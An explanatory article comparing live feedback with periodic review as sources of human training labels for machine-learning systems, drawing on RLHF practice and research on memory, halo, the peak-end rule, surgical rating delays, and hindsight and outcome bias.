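# Live Feedback or Periodic Review: How the Timing of Human Judgement Affects Training Labels

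## What differs between live feedback and periodic review?

Many machine-learning systems learn what counts as good behaviour from human judgements, called *labels*. A person judges something the system did, such as writing a sentence or putting a box on a shelf. A training program then adjusts the system to do more of what people approved of.

In *live feedback*, a person judges a decision while the system is making it, or within seconds. In *periodic review*, a person judges the decisions made since the last scheduled session. The *review cadence* is how often these sessions take place. Periodic review is easier to staff because nobody has to watch the system all day, but it may yield worse labels. This is hard to assess because switching from live feedback to periodic review changes several things at once, and there is no reason to expect them all to do the same harm.

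### How a judgement becomes a label

Labels exist to change the system's *policy*, the rule that maps situations to actions. A robot's policy may map a camera image to an arm movement, and a language model's policy maps what the user typed to a reply.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the kinds of feedback in them. The simplest is a score, where a person rates one decision by itself, on a scale or with a thumbs up or down. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two outputs. In a correction, the person states or shows what the system should have done, which takes more effort because they have to imagine an alternative.

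Human feedback for language models usually takes the form of comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are inconsistent when they put numbers on outputs, and that asking which of two is better avoids this problem. But a single comparison carries little information, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so training needs many of them.

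Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. The system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it may make a huge number of attempts. If a person had to reward each one, someone would always have to be present, and the system would have to wait for every answer. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would judge an output, and use its predictions as the rewards. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

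The usual way to fit a reward model to comparisons starts from a formula for the chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is chosen is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at three points it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

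With the reward model in place, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People can then label outputs from the improved policy and repeat the cycle. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. But periodic review is practical only because the reward model lets the policy keep training overnight on labels that people gave last week.

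### A key press and a stack of outputs

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) uses live feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people use it to train a program to play Tetris. The trainer watches the program play and presses "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove. While one piece is falling, the trainer judges where the program put the previous one. Pressing a key several times strengthens the signal, and the trainer can also give no feedback on a move. The actual training session lasts about fifteen minutes.

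TAMER fits a reward model, in the sense above, to predict the trainer's feedback, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does this during the session, so a press can change how the program plays moments later. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to the Atari game Bowling. It linked each signal to what the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier to address *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which action a piece of feedback refers to.

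*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different process, used to train OpenAI's language model InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors. A contractor reads a prompt and ranks four to nine outputs that the model has produced for it. Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Contractors also score overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contains made-up facts. They work from written instructions and can ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

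Commercial labelling has since come to resemble periodic review. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks to sort out the instructions and hopes that by week four or five the labels are visibly improving the model.

These two projects differ in more than timing. One has a single trainer giving scores, and the other has forty people giving comparisons. The Tetris trainer sees each move only once, while the contractors can reread an output as often as necessary. Even if one project had plainly better labels, that alone would not show how much timing contributed.

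### Five things that periodic review bundles together

Take a household robot whose owner goes over its week's work every Sunday. On Tuesday it stacked some heavy dishes on a high shelf.

Her judgement comes five days after the decision, and this gap is the *delay*. Live feedback has a delay too, because a human response always comes after the action it concerns, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) note in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Delay alone has surprisingly little effect, since a video of Tuesday's stacking is the same video on Sunday. The owner's standards may have changed by then, but most of the problems people fear from delay are caused by other things that tend to accompany it.

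The obvious difference is the role of memory. If the owner kept no record, she is *judging from memory*, and her label describes what she recalls of the stacking. If she has a video or a log, she is *judging from a record*. A late judgement doesn't have to come from memory, although people often assume it does. With a full record, a reviewer can judge five days or five months later, and can pause and replay what a live observer saw once. Real records do have gaps (the camera may have faced the wrong wall), and there the reviewer has to rely on memory or guesswork.

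By Sunday the owner may also know how things turned out. If the shelf gave way on Thursday, that tells her something about the weight of the dishes, but she may mark the decision down by more than the news justifies, which is called *outcome bias*. People usually learn outcomes after a delay, but some are visible right away. Knox and Stone told their trainers not to judge a Tetris move until it was complete, so every trainer saw at least the immediate result. Other outcomes remain unknown for a long time. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the output.

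Another difference is *batching*, judging many decisions in one sitting. The owner may be tired by the time the dishes come up as the thirtieth item on Sunday's list, just after a disaster with the laundry. Batching and lateness don't have to occur together either. The Tetris trainer judges many moves in fifteen minutes as they happen, while a reviewer could receive a single logged decision each morning.

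The last item, staleness, concerns the system rather than the reviewer. A *stale label* is a label on behaviour that the current version of the system no longer produces often. If the robot runs the same software all week, Sunday's labels are still fresh. But a thumbs up that a user gave within seconds can be stale if the developer trains on it a year later.

The table sets some common arrangements against the five.

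| Arrangement | Delay | Judging from memory | Outcome known | Many cases per sitting | Stale at training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses while an agent plays | Seconds | No | Immediate result only | Yes | Rarely |
| Thumbs up or down under a chatbot's reply | Seconds | No | Seldom | No | If stored for long |
| Paid comparison of stored outputs | Varies | No | Seldom | Yes | If the model has changed since |
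| Weekly review from memory | Days | Yes | Often | Yes | If the system changed that week |
| Weekly review of recordings that stop before the outcome | Days | No | No | Yes | If the system changed that week |
| One logged decision sent to a reviewer each day | About a day | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely |

A weekly review from memory can have all five problems, and it is probably what most people picture when they distrust periodic review. If the same reviewer works from recordings that stop before the outcome, two of the five disappear, even though the review is still weekly.

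### What makes a label worse

Labels can be worse in several ways. They can be *biased*, meaning wrong in a consistent direction, or *noisy*, meaning that the same person might well answer differently on another occasion. They can also be missing, since the Tetris trainer may skip a move, and an owner who works from memory may recall only six of the robot's forty jobs. Silence is hard to interpret because it may mean approval or just that nobody was paying attention.

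A label from a periodic review can also lack detail. If a reviewer labels forty decisions "fine this week", the training program gets no information about which of them were fine. Kaufmann and colleagues say that labels on single steps are easier to learn from but tedious for people to give.

None of the above necessarily means that the labels will produce a worse trained system, which is what matters in the end. Even a perfectly accurate label changes the reward model very little if the model already predicted it. Metz and colleagues treat informativeness, or how much a label adds to what the model has already learned, as a separate quality alongside low noise and low bias.

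For a score, it helps to write the label as a sum:

label = true value + memory error + outcome error + order error + random noise

The true value is the score the reviewer would give with the whole decision in view, time to think, and no knowledge of the outcome. This definition is partly a convenience, since there may be no such score for matters of taste, as Metz and colleagues concede. Memory error is the amount that faulty recollection adds to or subtracts from the score, and it is zero for a reviewer with a full record. Outcome error is the undeserved part of the reviewer's reaction to the outcome. Order error comes from the case's position in the session and the cases before it. Random noise is the remaining error. A live label may need another term for key presses that the training program links to the wrong action.

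The sum has no separate term for delay, because delay acts through the other terms. It has none for staleness, because a stale label can be entirely correct about something the system no longer does. The sum also treats the errors as independent, which is surely too simple, since a reviewer who remembers a decision poorly may rely more on its outcome.

Any of the three named errors can involve bias, noise or both, and the difference matters greatly when there are many labels. As an invented example, suppose a decision deserves 60 out of 100. Periodic reviewers all know that it ended badly, and each takes off 5 points for that. Their scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10. Live observers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 but, for this example, no bias, though real live observers have biases too. Averaging reduces the random noise in proportion to the square root of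 the number of independent labels, but it leaves the reviewers' shared 5-point bias unchanged.

| Labels averaged | Typical error, periodic reviewers | Typical error, live observers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of bias squared plus noise variance. With one label per decision, the periodic reviewers have a much lower typical error than the live observers. With twelve, the two groups have the same error. With more than twelve, the live observers have the lower error, while the periodic reviewers' error stays at about 5 points however many reviewers there are.

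Few projects collect a hundred labels on one decision, but a reward model roughly averages labels across similar cases. Random errors partly cancel, but a shared bias is indistinguishable from a preference in the training data, so it ends up in the scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues similarly warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

Comparing outputs protects against biases that affect all of them equally. If a reviewer takes 5 points off everything, the ranking stays correct because the differences between scores don't change, and the reward model depends only on those differences. But a reviewer who takes 5 points off only the outputs that ended badly can still get the ranking wrong. If A deserves 60 and ended badly, while B deserves 57 and ended well, A drops to 55 and the reviewer wrongly labels B as better.

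Shared bias is also harder to notice than noise. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An agreement rate like this roughly indicates how much individual judgements vary, but it can't be used to detect an error that everyone makes, since that would raise agreement. To find such errors, Metz and colleagues suggest mixing in cases whose correct answers are already settled and checking the labels against them.

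## What is lost when reviewers judge from memory?

By Sunday, the robot's owner has forgotten some of the week's jobs and remembers only the outline of others. Raz Groman and Sadeh (2025), in *The effects of delay on objective memory*, measured both kinds of loss over a single day. People studied lists of words, with a picture of a sea or a forest behind each word. They recalled about 8.5 words on average after a short distraction, and about 5 after 24 hours. For the words they recalled, they identified the correct background 82% of the time after the short delay and 68% of the time after a day. The words they recalled after a day kept much of their organisation, since people still tended to group words that had appeared close together or had related meanings.

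A word list is much simpler than a week of housework. But if the owner's memory works in a similar way, she will remember a few jobs fairly coherently and forget the others entirely. She will either leave those others unlabelled or guess.

People also forget the details of an event faster than its gist, as Demaree, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Video, text, and memory*. The owner may remember that the robot was clumsy on Tuesday long after she has forgotten how fast it worked or how it held the plates. If she then has to score speed, grip and tidiness separately, she may base all three scores on the clumsiness she remembers. Psychologists call it *halo* when one overall impression sets the ratings on separate qualities.

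Reviewers can also fill gaps in memory with their beliefs about which qualities go together. A reviewer who assumes that careful workers are slow may remember a careful job as a slow one. In the 1970s Shweder and D'Andrade argued that ratings from memory follow such beliefs more closely than they follow what people did. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, objected that the meanings of words shape how people observe behaviour as well as how they recall it. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes*, cites evidence that ratings made on the spot show the same impression-based biases. Live observers form impressions too, so live feedback would at best reduce halo rather than eliminate it.

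Later events can also change how people remember earlier ones. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched three videotaped lectures. The first was average, and the next two were either both good or both poor. Among people who rated the lectures after a delay, those who had seen the good lectures rated the average one higher than those who had seen the poor ones. This differs from outcome bias because the later lectures were not consequences of the first.

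The result matters for machine learning because a system in training is supposed to change. If the robot improved on Thursday, its owner may rate Tuesday's mediocre stacking too highly in retrospect, and her label would reward behaviour that the developer wants to train away. The experiment used a human lecturer, and the differences were large and deliberate, so the effect may be weaker for small improvements.

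### The most intense moment and the last one

Some reviewers give one score for the whole period instead of scoring each decision. Research on how people sum up their own experiences suggests that these reviewers would not weigh every moment equally.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) describes an experiment with short, plotless films that ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously while watching and gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of their ratings at the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall rating well, and the length of the film added nothing to the prediction. This pattern is known as the *peak-end rule*.

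The peak-end rule has held up well. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later summary of it. The first moment and the least intense one predicted the summary less well, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the summary about as well as the peak and end did. Bad weeks tend to have worse low points than good weeks, so the two predictors overlap, and people who follow the peak-end rule can still give summaries that track the average.

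A rating given from memory differs from the average of the individual ratings when one event is very unlike the rest. Suppose a robot does ten jobs in a week, nine of which deserve 70 out of 100 and one of which deserves 10. The average is 64. An owner who averages only the most extreme job and the last one would rate the week 40 if the bad job came in the middle, and 10 if it came last.

Most of this research asks people how they felt, whereas a reviewer has to say how well a system acted. The closest link is probably that in both cases people use whatever comes to mind most easily. The experimenters in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences* changed how memorable the negative items in a sequence were, and people's overall evaluations shifted as predicted. A broken plate is easier to remember than thirty intact ones, so I'd expect — 

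other things being equal — a weekly score from memory to give breakages too much weight.

The rule also has limits. In *First impressions or good endings?*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) compared the influence of beginnings and endings, and concluded that people's preferences depend on when you ask them. *Does network quality matter?* (2018), a study of mobile phone users, summarises research indicating that after months or years, people rely less on remembered moments and more on general knowledge. People who use a service continuously also adapt to it. A yearly review of a household robot may therefore reveal little about particular incidents and more about whether the owner has got used to the robot.

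### Surgeons who filled in the form late

Surgical training provides the most detailed figures on late ratings. Senior surgeons watch trainee surgeons, or residents, operate and then score several aspects of each performance on a form. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Measured Effect of Delay in Completing Operative Performance Ratings*, examined 895 such ratings that 19 surgeons gave 37 residents. For comparison, they had 17 surgeons watch eight performances and rate them immediately, producing another 45 ratings.

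The researchers counted how many forms had the same score on every item, how many had no written comment, and how many of the comments were purely general.

| Time between operation and rating | Ratings | Same score on every item | No written comment | Comments that were purely general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate group) | 45 | 2% | – | – |
| Up to 1 day | 116 | 42% | 46% | 5% for the first 3 days |
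| 2 to 3 days | 178 | 41% | 45% | 5% for the first 3 days |
| 4 to 14 days | 377 | 62% | 49% | 7% |
| More than 14 days | 224 | 87% | 70% | 47% |

The scores deteriorated sooner than the comments. Uniform scores became much more common after the third day, while the comments changed little until two weeks had passed. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all forms with a specific comment, which fell from about half in the first three days to about one in six after two weeks. Williams and colleagues concluded that training programmes should discourage ratings made more than three days after the operation and give them less weight.

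The conditions in the first two rows differed along with the delay, so the jump from 2% to 42% may not be the effect of a day's forgetting. The immediate raters only had to watch and rate, while the others were supervising surgery as part of their ordinary work. If forgetting had caused the jump, one would expect a further rise by the third day, and there was none. The 2% is also just one form out of 45.

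The rise after the third day is harder to dismiss, though it may not be due to memory. Surgeons who put off paperwork may also do it carelessly, and with only 19 surgeons, a few could account for many of the late forms. Surgeons may also have put off the forms for uneventful operations. Comparing each surgeon's prompt ratings with their late ones would help separate these explanations.

Whether the cause was forgetting or carelessness, the late forms contained less information about what the resident did well or badly. Uniform scores don't prove that a rating is inaccurate, since some residents are equally good at everything on the form. But that can't easily explain why scores were more uniform on late forms, because a resident's skills don't become more even when a reviewer delays filling out the form.

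Periodic summaries can be just as uniform. *Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents* covers 341 evaluations of trainee anaesthetists, each written at the end of a training placement. In 61% of them, the trainee got the same level on every item. Most of these evaluations (63%) arrived within a month of the placement's end, so extreme lateness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Summing up a placement in one set of scores may be enough to make the scores uniform.

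Some hospitals have acted on the surgical findings. SIMPL, a smartphone app for rating operations, gives the supervising surgeon 72 hours after an operation to complete the assessment. According to *When the first try fails*, the surgeon answers three multiple-choice questions and dictates some feedback, so the rating takes little effort.

### Checking late ratings against something else

Uniformity is an indirect sign of quality. *The timely completion of objective assessment tools for evaluation of technical skills* (2012) used a better test by checking whether residents in later years of training got higher scores. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat surgeons completed 468 evaluations of 29 residents, using a separate form for each of four procedures. Scores differed significantly between training years on all four forms when evaluations were completed within six days, but only on the tonsillectomy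 form when they were completed later.

This suggests that late ratings distinguished stronger residents from weaker ones less well, and labels for a reward model have to make a similar distinction. The evidence is still fairly weak. A difference can fail to reach significance because there are too few ratings, and finding significance in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. It is also unclear whether halo was the cause. The evaluators probably knew how senior each resident was, and relying on that general impression would have tended to preserve the differences between years. Careless or noisy scoring explains the result at least as well.

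A study of dental patients shows more directly how answers change over time. Houston, Richman and colleagues (2008), in *Does delayed measurement affect patient reports of provider performance?*, gave patients a short card as they left the dentist to record whether anyone at the practice had asked them about tobacco. Interviewers asked 150 of them the same question by telephone one to six months later.

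On the cards, 21% of patients had said yes, compared with 30% on the telephone. Of the 32 patients who had originally said yes, only half said so again. Of the 118 who had said no, 75% gave the same answer. Overall, 70% of the answers matched, but two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of yes and no would match about 61% of the time. Some patients had forgotten or misremembered the conversation, but 99% gave consistent answers about whether they themselves used tobacco.

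The longer the delay, the more patients said yes:

| Time since the visit | Said yes by telephone | Matched their own card |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter (under 1.5 months) | 22% | About 75% |
| Second quarter | 25% | About 75% |
| Third quarter | 31% | About 75% |
| Longest quarter (over 3.5 months) | 41% | 56% |

In the quarter with the shortest delays, the share of yes answers was close to the 21% on the cards, even though about a quarter of individual answers had changed, because errors in both directions roughly cancelled out. At longer delays the errors leaned towards yes, so averaging over more patients would not have removed them. Houston and colleagues suggest that unsure patients tend to say yes, perhaps to protect the dentist. Some may also have confused the visit with another.

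The researchers also asked 182 tobacco users whether anyone had advised them to quit. The share who said yes rose from 38% on the cards to 51% six months later. When the researchers ranked the 60 practices by these answers, about half moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Some reshuffling was inevitable with about three patients per practice, but the pattern was similar among practices with more than five reports.

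These patients were recalling whether something happened, which is easier to check than a judgement of quality, and most of them waited far longer than a weekly reviewer would. The study therefore provides little evidence about a five-day delay, but it does show that memory errors can have a consistent direction.

### When a day's delay made ratings better

Laboratory results are more encouraging. Murphy and Balzer (1986), in *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations*, had two groups of students (46 and 36 people) watch four videotaped lectures. The students rated half of the tapes immediately and the other half from memory the next day. The next-day ratings had more halo, as the researchers expected, but they were also more accurate.

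To measure accuracy, the researchers needed correct answers. They used tapes on which actors gave lectures of planned quality, and experts studied the tapes and scored them. A student's ratings can differ from the experts' in four ways, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach set out in 1955:

- *Elevation* concerns the overall level of the ratings. A student who gives everyone half a point too much has an elevation error and no other.
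- *Differential elevation* concerns the lecturers' overall scores relative to one another, such as whether the best lecturer comes out on top.
- *Stereotype accuracy* concerns the qualities across all lecturers, such as whether they were generally better prepared than they were at speaking.
- *Differential accuracy* concerns each lecturer's own strengths and weaknesses, after allowing for the other three.

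Each is a distance from the experts' scores, so a lower number is better. Their squares add up to the total squared error:

average squared error = EL² + DEL² + SA² + DA²

Halo should harm the last two most, because a student who gives a lecturer the same score for everything can't show that the lecturer prepared well but spoke badly. Yet according to Tallarigo, Murphy and Balzer found an improvement after a day on exactly those two.

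Murphy and Balzer's explanation is that a general impression may preserve the useful information about a lecturer while irrelevant detail drops away. To see how, suppose a student's impression of each of eight qualities is off by about 0.6 points, at random, and the lecturer's true scores typically lie 0.3 points from their average. If the student gives the average of the eight impressions as the score for every quality, the typical error is √(0.3² + 0.6²/8), or about 0.37. This is smaller than 0.6 because averaging removes most of the random error and the true scores differ little from one another. If the true scores typically lie 0.8 points from their average, averaging gives an error of about 0.83, and the student would have done better to keep the separate impressions.

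The taped lectures were close to the first case. Tallarigo used the same tapes and found that the experts' scores for different qualities had a correlation of about 0.95, so a lecturer who was good at one thing was good at nearly everything. Most of his raters (88%) showed less halo than the experts' scores did, meaning they saw differences between qualities that the experts did not. Raters with more halo tended to score better on differential accuracy.

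The experts may have had halo of their own, which would make a student who shared it look accurate. Kozlowski and Kirsch raised this concern in 1987, and Tallarigo replies that the experts could study the tapes and did not have to rely on memory. The experts' scores also agreed well with the levels the scriptwriters had intended.

Tallarigo's own experiment was larger and covered longer delays. He analysed ratings from 293 students, who each watched four lectures of five to seven minutes. He randomly assigned them to rate the lectures immediately or after one, two or seven days.

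| Distance from the experts' scores (lower is better) | Immediate | 1 day | 2 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Differential elevation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Only differential elevation and one measure of halo error varied significantly with delay. On both, the one-day group did best and was significantly better than the two-day group, but no delayed group was significantly worse than the people who rated immediately. Tallarigo concluded that delays of up to a week had few strong effects. He also reported that earlier studies disagreed. One found lower accuracy after a week, and another found no clear effect after two days.

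The two measures that improved in Murphy and Balzer's study did not change in Tallarigo's, so it would be unwise to count on delay to improve ratings. Practice may have contributed to the earlier result, since Murphy and Balzer's students had used the rating form once before they came back, while Tallarigo's raters used it only once.

For comparison labels, differential elevation matters most, because choosing the better of two outputs requires only an overall ranking, not scores on separate qualities. It was 0.58 for immediate ratings and 0.61 after a week, which is encouraging for a weekly review. But the lecturers were different people who gave different performances, and the form had a photograph of each. A robot's forty jobs are all done by the same robot, and many look alike, so the owner could easily confuse them.

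When reviewers score qualities separately, a general impression loses the differences between those qualities that the developer wants the labels to capture. For example, a language model's answer can be fluent but false, and a robot can be quick but careless.

The students' ratings held up for a week, while the surgeons' deteriorated within two weeks. The students had only four short lectures to remember, knew they might have to rate them later, and came back at a set time to do so. The surgeons had to fit the forms around their other work. Giving reviewers a fixed time may therefore matter more than shortening the delay by a few days, although no experiment here varied the two separately.

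### Notes and recordings

Tallarigo did not allow his raters to take notes, so his results apply to unaided memory. An owner could keep a diary of the robot's work and use it on Sunday. The dental cards were a simple version of this, following a method called *ecological momentary assessment*, in which people record an experience as soon as possible after it happens. The cards took patients about two minutes in a pilot test, and in the main study patients completed and returned 80% of the cards they were given.

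The owner can still judge a decision afresh on Sunday if her note describes what happened, such as "heavy plates, top shelf, took a minute". If she writes only "clumsy", she has already judged it live, and on Sunday she will probably just copy that judgement, including any errors. She is also more likely to write about breakages than about uneventful jobs, so her diary could reproduce the peak-end pattern. Choosing in advance which jobs to note would avoid this.

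Written accounts can also interfere with memory. Earlier research found that describing an event in words can make people remember it less well, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. Demaree and colleagues showed 649 people two-minute videos, along with a text about what supposedly happened afterwards, and tested their memory up to a week later. Emotional texts impaired memory of the video the most, whether people read them before or after watching. An alarming incident report might weaken a reviewer's memory of the incident in the same way, though the texts in the experiment were fictional and described events that the videos did not show.

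Confidence ratings might help a developer decide which labels to trust, but they are an imperfect guide. Raz Groman and Sadeh describe a study in which witnesses to a filmed crime were slightly overconfident at first and underconfident after a week or a month. In another study, people's confidence fell over time even though their memory did not get worse.

A recording avoids most of these problems, but reviewing it takes time. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that time for people who label their own emotions. Developers use these labels to train models that recognise emotion. Players normally have to rewatch a whole game session to label it. PREFAB predicts where a player's excitement changed sharply, collects labels only around those points, and estimates the values in between. In a test with 25 people, it reduced their workload and made them more confident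 without lowering the quality of the labels.

The players were labelling their own feelings, which a video can't show, so they still had to rely partly on memory. A reviewer who judges whether a robot stacked dishes safely can see most of the evidence on the screen. But if that reviewer watches only selected segments, a dangerous action that looks uneventful may fall between them and receive an estimated label without anyone having looked at it.

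## Does knowing how a decision turned out make the judgement worse?

With a recording, the robot's owner no longer has to rely on memory. But when she watches Tuesday's stacking on Sunday, she already knows that the shelf gave way on Thursday, and that knowledge can distort her label in two ways.

She may believe that the collapse was easier to foresee than it was. This is *hindsight bias*, which distorts her estimate of how likely the outcome was, while outcome bias distorts her judgement of how good the decision was. The two often occur together, since a decision looks careless if its bad result seems to have been obvious. But a person who knows that a bet had a 90% chance of paying off can still call it foolish after it loses, which is outcome bias without hindsight bias.

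### Why past events look predictable

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, which was false for three of the groups.

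| Outcome of the war | Probability from people who were told nothing | Probability from people who were told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The last column adds up to about 170%. The same passage seemed to point towards whichever ending people heard. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events, and the probability rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

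Hearing the outcome also changed which facts people thought mattered. Those who heard that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the shelf fell may pick out the one moment in the video when it seems to sag.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably achieves little. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. When a further 94 students had to guess the answers of people who had not heard the outcome, the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

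Later research supports this. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). With an effect of that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. The bias was weaker for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, which is mildly encouraging because reviewers judge real events.

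In an earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size, so the two analyses differ more in how they describe the effect than in how large they found it to be.

Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. Both failed studies also examined depressive symptoms and have very similar titles, so they may not be independent. The bias may also consist of several effects that don't always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their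 earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand.

The memory effect matters for periodic review because an owner who says "I knew that shelf would go" may sincerely misremember having had doubts on Tuesday. Fischhoff reports a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred.

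The effect of hindsight can also last. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome judged how likely it had been, once with hindsight and once as if they didn't know what had happened. The order varied. Two weeks later, everyone judged it again as if they didn't know. Those who had made the hindsight judgement second in the first session gave the actual outcome a 63% chance, compared with 54% for the others. An owner who has thought of the stacking as an obvious mistake since Thursday may find it harder to judge fairly on Sunday.

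### The same decision with two endings

To measure outcome bias separately, a researcher has to tell people everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds. Baron and Hershey did this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In five studies, students read about medical decisions or gambles and rated, for example, the quality of the thinking behind them. The students gave better ratings when things turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

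The first of those studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man who can't work because of a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead. Half of the participants read that the operation succeeded and half that it failed, and all of them rated the decision from −3 to 3.

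Participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. They had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before they could continue, so a mistaken belief about the odds is unlikely to explain the result. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, although the confidence interval is wide (0.21 to 1.08).

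The original study found a smaller effect, between 0.21 and 0.53. Its participants saw the same decision with both endings, and some remembered their first rating and repeated it. The two studies also calculated effect size differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A weekly reviewer is more like the replication's participants, because each of the robot's decisions has only one ending.

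Outcome bias doesn't appear in every experiment. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested for it in judgements of whether a decision was ethical, and its main planned analysis did not reproduce the original result.

Knowing the outcome can also sway experts who judge such decisions as part of their job, not just students and online participants. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that was identical except for the severity of the injury. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

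That study can't show whether severe injuries lowered the ratings or mild ones raised them, because every reviewer knew some outcome. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) adds a comparison with reviewers who weren't told the outcome. The researchers gave 191 Dutch physicians four emergency cases and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly, or stopped before the outcome. They had set the quality of care in each case in advance. The table shows how many physicians rated the care as adequate in three of the four cases.

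| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, knowing of a bad outcome lowered physicians' approval of the care, while knowing of a good one changed it very little. In the chest pain case, few physicians approved of the care to begin with, so a bad outcome could not lower the figure much, but a good outcome seems to have led some to excuse poor care. In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent. If so, it does the most harm to labels on debatable decisions, where a developer has the most to learn from a good judgement.

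The same physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, they said 15% if they had read no outcome and 32% if they had read a bad one. One more case can justify a small change in the estimate. If a physician's 15% rested on 100 similar patients, one more bad outcome should raise it to about 16%. A rise to 32% would make sense for someone who had seen only about four such patients, but these physicians had an average of nearly 14 years' experience.

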